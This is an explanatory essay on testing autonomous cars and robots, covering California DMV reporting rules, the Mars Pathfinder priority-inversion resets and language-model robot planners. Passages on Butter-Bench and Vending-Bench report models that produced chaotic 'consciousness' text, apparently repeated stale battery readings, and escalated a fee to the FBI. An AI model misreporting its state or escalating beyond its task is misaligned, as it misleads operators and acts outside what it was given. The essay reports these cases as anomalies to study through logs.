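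Before putting any car on the road, a company needs a DMV permit, and to get one it has to describe its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car does not pose an unreasonable risk. The description must cover how the company investigates incidents and finds their root causes, which in effect means how it closes its anomaly reports.

The DMV can also stop the tests by suspending or revoking the company's permit if it finds an unreasonable risk or if the company fails to answer a request for information. It normally has to give 15 days' notice, but must act immediately if there is an imminent hazard, meaning that a severe injury is substantially likely before anyone could finish an investigation. After a suspension, the company may not test on public roads until it has described how it dealt with the problem. The company can demand a hearing.

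A regulator may hesitate to use a measure as drastic as suspension. Under new rules, the California DMV can instead limit the number of cars, their speed, or where and in what weather they drive, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). This is like keeping people 2 m away from the plant robot while its developers repair it.

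Unlike a colleague at the same company, the DMV is independent of the developers, but it still depends heavily on what the companies report. Police notices are a partial exception, because an officer who sees a car run a red light does not need the company's log. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, adds that the DMV can demand information about "risky vehicle behavior" as well as traffic violations.

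A notice doesn't automatically come with a fine. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman says a fine of a few hundred dollars would mean little to a big company. He sees some merit in the argument that keeping score is enough to make a company improve, but he thinks what happens afterwards matters more than whether there is a fine.

### The dispute over disengagements

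The biggest change in the rules was the end of the disengagement report. Since 2014, companies had reported every year how often their cars left autonomous mode because of a failure or a safety concern. The press often ranked companies by these numbers, which were a poor basis for comparison. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), which announced the reports for December 2024 to November 2025, warns that they are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

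Suppose Company A reports 40 disengagements in 100,000 miles and Company B reports 10 over the same distance. This difference could arise even if B's cars are no better. A may tell its drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt, while B's drivers wait until a crash is close. A may also test in a crowded city and B on an empty highway. If the public judges companies by this number, each has a reason to let its drivers wait longer, which makes the tests more dangerous.

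The disengagement count is more useful for comparisons within one company. If company A's disengagements fall from 40 to 20 on the same roads with the same instructions, its software has probably improved, though its drivers may just trust the car more.

The California DMV first proposed its new rules in April 2025. During the comment period, stakeholders asked it to require reports of system failures instead of disengagements, arguing that companies were spending effort reporting routine events that had nothing to do with safety. The DMV agreed in its December 2025 revision, and its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* presents the change as a way to focus on safety-critical events. After a second revision in early 2026, its *Final Statement of Reasons* concluded that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

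The old rule in the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, covered only deactivations after a detected failure or those in which safe operation required the driver to take control immediately. Companies did not have to report a driver taking over to park for lunch. The DMV's argument is weaker than it looks because the DMV describes the rule as covering any deactivation, including routine ones. If some companies reported routine events anyway and others did not, that is a good reason to distrust the numbers, but a clearer definition might have solved the problem.

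A bill in the 2023–24 session of the California Legislature would have extended disengagement reports from test cars to cars already in ordinary service.

The new rule requires a company to report every system failure that makes a driver take over, even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened without the driver. Otherwise, the company could leave out a failure whenever its simulation showed no crash.

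But the new rule may miss the kind of event that Lutz and Mikulski found informative. Suppose a test car moves too close to a cyclist and the driver takes over. The company examines the log and finds that every program worked as designed, because nobody had written a requirement for a cyclist in that position. The old rule counted this as a disengagement because safety required the driver to act, but under the new rule the company could decide that there was no malfunction and report nothing. The DMV might disagree, because its definition also includes degraded performance, but it might never learn of the event.

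The hard-braking report leaves less room for such decisions, because a program can calculate it from the log. Braking at 5 m/s² for half a second reduces a car's speed by only 2.5 m/s, so the car has to brake harder or for longer to reach the 3 m/s reduction that the rule requires. The company must also state what object the car reacted to, or "no recognized object", which would show whether cars were braking for things that are not there. The cyclist would still be missing from this report if the driver braked or the road had a speed limit of 25 mph.

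## Why routine logs can reveal behaviour nobody programmed

The testers routinely logged the plant robot's heading for the whole run, which allowed them to find its hesitation at the hose even though they had not set out to record indecision.

### Where unprogrammed behavior comes from

The hesitation came from interacting components, which are only one source of unprogrammed behavior:

| Source | What the plant robot might do | What the log would show |
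|---|---|---|
| Interacting components | Turn from side to side at a hose | Heading commands that reverse every second |
| Conditions outside the design | Turn back from a cloud of steam that its laser scanner registers as a wall | An obstacle that appears and dissolves within a minute |
| Worn hardware | Drift to the left because a knee has worked loose | A growing gap between the commanded and the measured knee angle |
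| Learned controller | Shorten its steps on rubber matting unlike any floor in its training | A change in step length at the edge of the mat |
| Language-model planner | Skip a gauge because of an old "out of service" sign | No visit to that gauge, and perhaps a planner message about the sign |

A language-model planner is a large language model that receives the task, sensor data and camera images and picks the robot's next command. Nobody specifies in advance which command it will pick in each situation.

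An unplanned act is not evidence that the robot has a goal. Noise in the laser readings was enough to explain why the robot turned at the hose, though someone watching might have thought it was reluctant to go on.

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that looked even more deliberate. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 was steering a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot around an office when the robot walked into a small trash can, caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of meters before the researchers stopped the robot. The model had written in its reasoning that the can was to the left of a crosshair on the camera picture and therefore out of the way, but the can was straight ahead. A model's written reasoning may not show what caused its action, but here a misjudgment of position is enough to explain what the robot did.

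To show that a robot was pursuing a goal nobody gave it, testers would need a pattern across several runs that is hard to explain as a mistake. For example, the robot might keep finding new ways to reach the same result each time they blocked the old one.

### The argument and its weak points

The claim that routine logs can reveal unprogrammed behavior rests on four premises:

1. The behavior affects something that the log records.
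2. The recording does not depend on anyone suspecting the behavior.
3. Someone compares the record with an expectation.
4. The difference stands out from noise.

If all four are true, a reviewer can find behavior that nobody foresaw. Each of them can fail, though.

A robot can do damage without changing anything in its log. If the plant robot's foot scrapes the insulation off a cable, the joint readings may look like those of any other step. Most physical behavior is easier to detect, because a robot moves by using its motors, which usually affects several recorded quantities at once. The Go2's leg motors probably worked harder while it was dragging the trash can, even though nobody had planned to record contact with trash cans. To detect effects limited to the surroundings, like the damaged cable, the testers need to use an outside camera or walk the route after the run.

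Designers also choose what to log based on what they expect to go wrong. NASA (2013) published an engineer's recollection of the last minutes before the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft entered the Martian atmosphere in 1997. The spacecraft had sent an unexpected message that resembled the behavior of an older version of its software, and both versions were still on board. The version number would have shown which one was running, but the team had not set up the spacecraft to send it. They had no time to request it, because they had barely ten minutes left to order a restart and a signal took eleven minutes to arrive.

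Designers decide what a log records, but they mostly choose quantities rather than behaviors. A team that logs the plant robot's speed to check the stop requirement will also have a record if the robot creeps out of its dock at night. The more a team records, the less it depends on correctly guessing what the robot might do. Kelo's engineers gave up some of this benefit by recording only selected topics.

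A general expectation can reveal behaviour that nobody has imagined. For example, the robot's hesitation violates the expectation that it "should walk to the pump without stopping", even though that expectation does not mention hoses or laser noise. Harmless events also violate such a general expectation, so a reviewer has to look at every stop and decide whether it was reasonable. Some reviewers never compare the log with an expectation, as happened with Spirit's shrinking free memory.

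Noise can hide small effects. Suppose the plant robot's walking network has learned to walk 2 cm closer to one wall of a corridor whenever a worker is there. Its path normally varies with a standard deviation of 5 cm, so about two thirds of its walks are within 5 cm of the average path. Nobody could detect a 2 cm shift from a single run.

Averages can reveal it. If the log contains 100 walks with a worker and 100 without, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

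5 × √(2/100) ≈ 0.7 cm.

A difference of 2 cm is almost three times as large, and chance alone would produce a difference that large in about one in 200 comparisons.

However, someone has to think of sorting the walks by whether a worker was there, even though nobody had to suspect anything for the walks to be recorded. A program could try every way of sorting them, but if it made 200 comparisons on a robot with no such habits, it would still find about one difference of this size by chance. The testers would have to confirm any difference it found with new runs.

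### The resets on Mars Pathfinder

Mars Pathfinder, a stationary lander with a small rover, landed on 4 July 1997. Its computer later began to reset itself during work on the surface. The story became famous through an email by Mike Jones of Microsoft, Jones (1997), *What really happened on Mars Rover Pathfinder*. Jones had heard a talk by David Wilner of Wind River Systems, the company that made the lander's operating system. About 400 people forwarded the email to Glenn Reeves, who had led the lander's software team and later co-wrote the account of Spirit's fault. He replied with his own version, Reeves's *What really happend on Mars?*

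The lander's computer ran many tasks, and higher-priority tasks could interrupt lower-priority ones. Eight times a second, the computer exchanged data with the instruments and other hardware. A distribution task passed on the new data. Then a scheduling task, which had an even higher priority, set up the next exchange and checked whether the distribution task had finished. If it hadn't, the computer reset.

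The task for the weather instrument had a low priority. Unlike most of the others, it received its data through a message channel protected by a lock, which only one task could hold at a time. The resets happened like this:

1. The weather task took the lock.
2. Before it could release the lock, several medium-priority tasks interrupted it.
3. The distribution task started, tried to send new weather data, and had to wait for the lock.
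4. The medium-priority tasks carried on. They had priority over the weather task, so it could not run and release the lock.
5. The scheduling task started, found that the distribution task had not finished, and declared an error. The computer reset.

Engineers call this priority inversion, because medium-priority tasks hold up a more urgent one. Each program ran as written, but nobody had intended the result.

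A reset ended the activities controllers had ordered for that day, and any unfinished ones had to wait until the next day. Jones writes that each reset also lost data, but Reeves says the computer recovered the data it had already collected because its working memory still had power.

The sources also give different dates for the first resets. Jones puts them a few days into the mission, while the introduction to *A Conversation with Glenn Reeves* (1999), an interview in the programming magazine *Dr. Dobb's*, gives 27 September. Reeves gives no date, but he mentions a way of resuming interrupted activities that the team began to use only later in the surface mission. That fits better with the earlier date.

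The lander reported a missed deadline but not why the distribution task was late. To find the cause, the engineers used a trace facility in the flight software. It recorded low-level events, such as interrupts and messages between tasks, in ring buffers and produced a very long printout on request. They could not get this printout from Mars, so they repeatedly ran the same activities on a replica in the laboratory. The scheduling task already contained an instruction to stop the trace and print it when this error occurred, so they could test the flight software without changing it or its timing.

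According to Jones, the replica finally reset early in the morning, when only one engineer was still there. In his first account, Reeves says the failure took less than 18 hours to occur, and that the cause was then obvious. In his later article, *Priority Inversion*, the 18 hours also include the diagnosis and the most likely repair.

The trace facility is good evidence that a record can reveal something its designers did not suspect. David Cummings, a JPL software engineer, had built it to find a different fault in an early version of the operating system, not to catch a weather task that held a lock for too long. But somebody on the team had foreseen that the distribution task might be late and had set the software to save the trace if it was.

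The fix was to switch on priority inheritance, which temporarily gives a task holding a lock the priority of the most urgent task waiting for that lock. The weather task would then have run ahead of the medium-priority tasks and released the lock in time. JPL had protected several other critical locks this way but missed this one. Wind River had left the option off by default to make the software faster.

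The setting was global, so the change would affect every lock of this type created afterwards. Wind River's engineers analyzed the effect on performance and expected it to be minimal. JPL analyzed and tested the changed software extensively before altering the lander's copy.

Jones says the engineers sent a short program that the operating system's built-in interpreter ran on the lander. Reeves says they did not use the interpreter, but sent only the differences between the old software and the new, and that a special program on the lander made many checks and changed the stored copy. Dr. Dobb's adds that the team always kept one of the two original copies intact so the computer would have a clean version to start from. Jones and Reeves both report that the change fixed the problem.

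### Two accounts of the earlier resets

The same fault had appeared before Pathfinder landed. In Jones's version, JPL's engineers later confessed to Wilner that one or two resets had occurred during months of preflight tests. They could not reproduce or explain the resets, and in a "response of denial" decided the cause was probably a hardware glitch.

Reeves agrees that the team saw the problem and could not repeat it, but he insists that nobody forgot it or thought it unimportant. "We had our priorities right," he writes. The engineers gave it a lower priority because they were concentrating on the entry and landing software, and then they ran out of time. They also knew the computer would recover from a reset, and they had tested several resets in a row during a simulated descent.

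Both accounts are imperfect evidence. Jones was repeating Wilner's report of what JPL's engineers had said. Reeves was there, but he was defending his own team's decision. He also admits that Wilner had asked him about the fault before the talk. Reeves could not find his notes and described it incorrectly from memory, so some of the mistakes in the famous version may have come from him.

A dated anomaly report from before the landing could settle the dispute. A finding of "probably hardware" would support Jones, and "cause unknown, lower priority" would support Reeves. The report would also show when the resets happened. Reeves says only that they came before the landing, so some may have happened during the seven-month flight.

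Reeves's reasoning is plausible, since a failed landing would have ended the mission, while a reset on the surface lost at most the rest of a day. But whichever account is right, somebody had noticed the anomaly, and the engineers had no way to reproduce it. The fault occurred only when weather data and heavily loaded medium-priority tasks coincided, and before launch the team tested only up to the highest data rates it expected. On Mars, the radio link supported higher rates, and the lander did proportionally more scientific work.

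### Butter-Bench and the robot that could not dock

In *Butter-Bench* (2025), Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues tested language-model planners at their company, Andon Labs. Their robot, a TurtleBot 4, looks like a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray. Conventional software drew its map and avoided obstacles, while the language model picked commands, such as to drive, turn, take a photo, dock or message someone.

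The complete task was to fetch butter from the kitchen, deliver it to a person and return to the dock within 15 minutes. Five smaller tasks tested parts of this, such as noticing that the person had left their desk. Each model attempted each task five times. For comparison, three people operated the robot through a web page without knowing the tasks or the layout of the rooms in advance.

| Planner | All six tasks | Complete delivery | Route in several steps |
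|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% | 40% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 40% | 0% |
| Gemini ER 1.5 | 27% | 0% | 20% |
| Grok 4 | 23% | 40% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| People | 95% | 100% | 100% |

With 30 runs per model, only a single run separates first place from second.

The route task allowed the robot to travel at most 4 m per command, so the planner had to break up the journey to the kitchen. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in three of its five runs, one of the best scores. A reviewer who checked only whether the robot arrived would have passed those runs, but the researchers also read the logs and put the successes down to luck. The models repeatedly picked points on a straight line to the kitchen without regard for walls. After several failed attempts, the robot had accidentally drifted round the corner and was close enough to reach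 the kitchen with one command.

In another surprise, a planner steered the robot down stairs until the researchers told it that the robot had wheels. After that the planner avoided stairs, but when the robot approached some to photograph them as a warning, it drove off the edge.

The strangest behaviour appeared early in development, before the scored runs. The robot's battery was running low, its charging dock had malfunctioned, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 kept receiving the same instruction to dock. At first it responded sensibly, reporting that docking had timed out with the battery at 19% and recommending that someone check the dock's power and remove any obstacles. By what it called loop 21, it was writing a parody of a computer crash in which the system had "achieved consciousness and chosen chaos". Later replies included a therapy session for the robot's "docking anxiety" and a musical about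 its failure to dock.

The researchers found pages of unexpected text, including a musical, when they read the model's recorded output. Nobody had programmed this behaviour or set up the log to detect it, but it was easy to spot among the status reports. A formal check of the docking requirement would have shown only that the robot did not dock.

The text did not appear to make the robot do anything dangerous, but it made useful information harder to find. The early advice to check the dock was good, but a later reply called for an exorcism.

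The replies in the published excerpts also give the same battery level, voltage and current (19%, 14.11 V and −0.91 A) from the second attempt to loop 25, although readings from a battery in use normally change a little. The model may have been copying old numbers instead of taking new readings, or the robot may have kept sending it outdated readings. The robot's battery log could show which had happened.

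The model had presumably learned from many stories about desperate machines, and one reply quotes the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The text is therefore not evidence that the model was distressed or wanted anything.

Like JPL's engineers, Sharrock and colleagues tried to reproduce the anomaly, but newer models did not repeat it. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt but went no further. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 interview, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson likewise says later models only "kind of" did it. His colleague Axel Backlund is less certain about the cause than Sharrock and colleagues were, and says the charger was either unplugged or not working.

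Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced similar text without a robot. In Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulation of a vending machine business, the model decided to close the business but could not stop a daily fee of two dollars. It reported the fee to the FBI as cybercrime and sent increasingly urgent messages when it got no answer. In both cases the model faced a problem that stayed the same whatever it did. The plant robot's testers could create this condition by switching off the dock and ordering the robot to dock 30 times, then read what the planner writes.

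Petersson argues in the interview that worrying behavior is less interesting if newer models show less of it. That makes sense for following the progress of language models, but a robot's testers have to deal with the model in their robot. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) reports that by repeatedly rejecting models' answers, researchers could reliably produce text resembling distress in Google's Gemma and Gemini models, but not in any of the others they tested. A team that switches planners could therefore bring the problem back, even if the new planner is better at everything else.

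Later robot results come from different tests, so they are not directly comparable with the Butter-Bench scores. Berman and colleagues found that newer models were generally better at steering robots, but none they tested could steer the Go2 through one lap of the office corridors using its camera. Grok 4.1 Fast detected the reflection of its target table in a glass door and sent the robot charging towards the door until someone stopped it.

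In *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a real robot in household tasks without any examples to learn from. It succeeded in 80.0% of trials that mainly required choosing where to touch an object and lining things up. Its success rate fell to 47.6% when it also had to control how hard it pressed, and to zero when it had to do this while changing its points of contact.

### How many runs it takes to see rare behavior

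Suppose the plant robot does something strange in one run out of 200 on average. The chance that a particular run is normal is 0.995, so the chance that 100 runs are all normal is

0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61.

The testers therefore have only about a 39% chance of recording the behavior in 100 runs:

| Number of runs | Chance that the behavior occurs at least once |
|---|---|
| 100 | 39% |
| 200 | 63% |
| 598 | 95% |
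| 1,000 | 99% |

If testers see nothing strange in 100 runs, strange behaviour may still be fairly common. If it occurred in 3% of runs, the chance of 100 normal runs would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. The testers can therefore rule out only rates above about 3% at 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of normal runs gives approximately this limit. For a robot that makes 20 trips a day, a 3% rate would mean strange behaviour about four times a week.

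These figures hold only if a reviewer notices the behaviour every time it occurs. If reviewers catch it only 60% of the time, the chance of finding it in 100 runs falls from 39% to 26%.

They also assume that the test runs resemble those in service. Pathfinder's engineers could have repeated a lightly loaded test hundreds of times without causing a reset. Knowing the conditions in which a fault occurs can save a lot of work. Suppose the plant robot behaves strangely only when there is a hose on its route and a worker nearby. Those conditions arise in one run in 20, and the behaviour appears in one in ten of those runs. If the testers recreate the conditions every time, they need 29 runs instead of 598 for a 95% chance of seeing it.

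To reproduce unexpected behaviour, engineers must first know or guess the conditions that led to it. Once the behaviour has occurred, they can use the log to see what else was happening at the time. JPL's engineers could do this after the resets on Mars, so they knew which activities to repeat.

Simulation makes large numbers of runs practical. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) describes a safety benchmark for language models that direct a humanoid robot. Most testing takes place in simulation, where each model goes through more than 1,000 scenarios with invented sensor data and occasional tool failures. Trials on a real Unitree G1 humanoid then check whether the models follow the safety rules to the same extent. A thousand runs would almost certainly be enough to record behavior that occurs once in 200, but only if someone thought to simulate its cause, such as the plant robot's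 worn knee or the cloud of steam.

Tests may miss rare behavior even when simulated and real results match closely. In *LLM4Robot-Bench*, GPT-6 Astra had the same number of successes in simulation and reality on ten of the 16 tasks, and the counts differed by one on the other six. But each task had only three trials in each setting, and behavior that occurs once in 200 runs has about a 1.5% chance of appearing in three.
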